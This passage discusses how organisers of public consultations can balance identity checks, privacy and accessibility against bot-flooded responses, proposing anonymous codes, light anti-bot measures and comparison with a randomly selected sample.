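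Strong identity checks reduce privacy. Someone who admits in a consultation that they use an AI system to discuss an illness, or who criticises their government, may not want their name next to the answer. The UK consultation on youth vaping included 248 respondents aged 13 to 17, and few of them would have wanted to send identity documents to the health department. An organiser can reduce the risk by having a separate body check identities and issue each person one anonymous code. The organiser can then confirm that each code is valid and unique without seeing who holds it. Respondents still have to trust the two bodies not to combine their records.

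Checks also discourage honest people who find them difficult or tiresome. Bot Mutiny quotes Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, who observed that every barrier against bots makes it harder for real people to take part. Maani and Gilmore suggest lighter measures, such as CAPTCHAs and limits on the number of responses from one IP address, and acknowledge that these make bot submissions harder but don't prevent them. An IP limit also affects people who share a connection, such as in a library or student residence.

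An organiser could use an open form to collect arguments and a randomly selected group to measure how many people agree. The open form keeps everyone's right to speak, and an attacker gains much less from flooding it if nobody reports its totals as public opinion. The organiser can also compare the two results. If 81% of open responses oppose a rule but only 20% of 1,000 randomly selected people do, chance accounts for no more than about 2.5 points of the difference. The rest could come from bots, an organised campaign of real people or the usual tendency of opponents to respond more often. Staff would then know which question to investigate before turning its answers into a rule.
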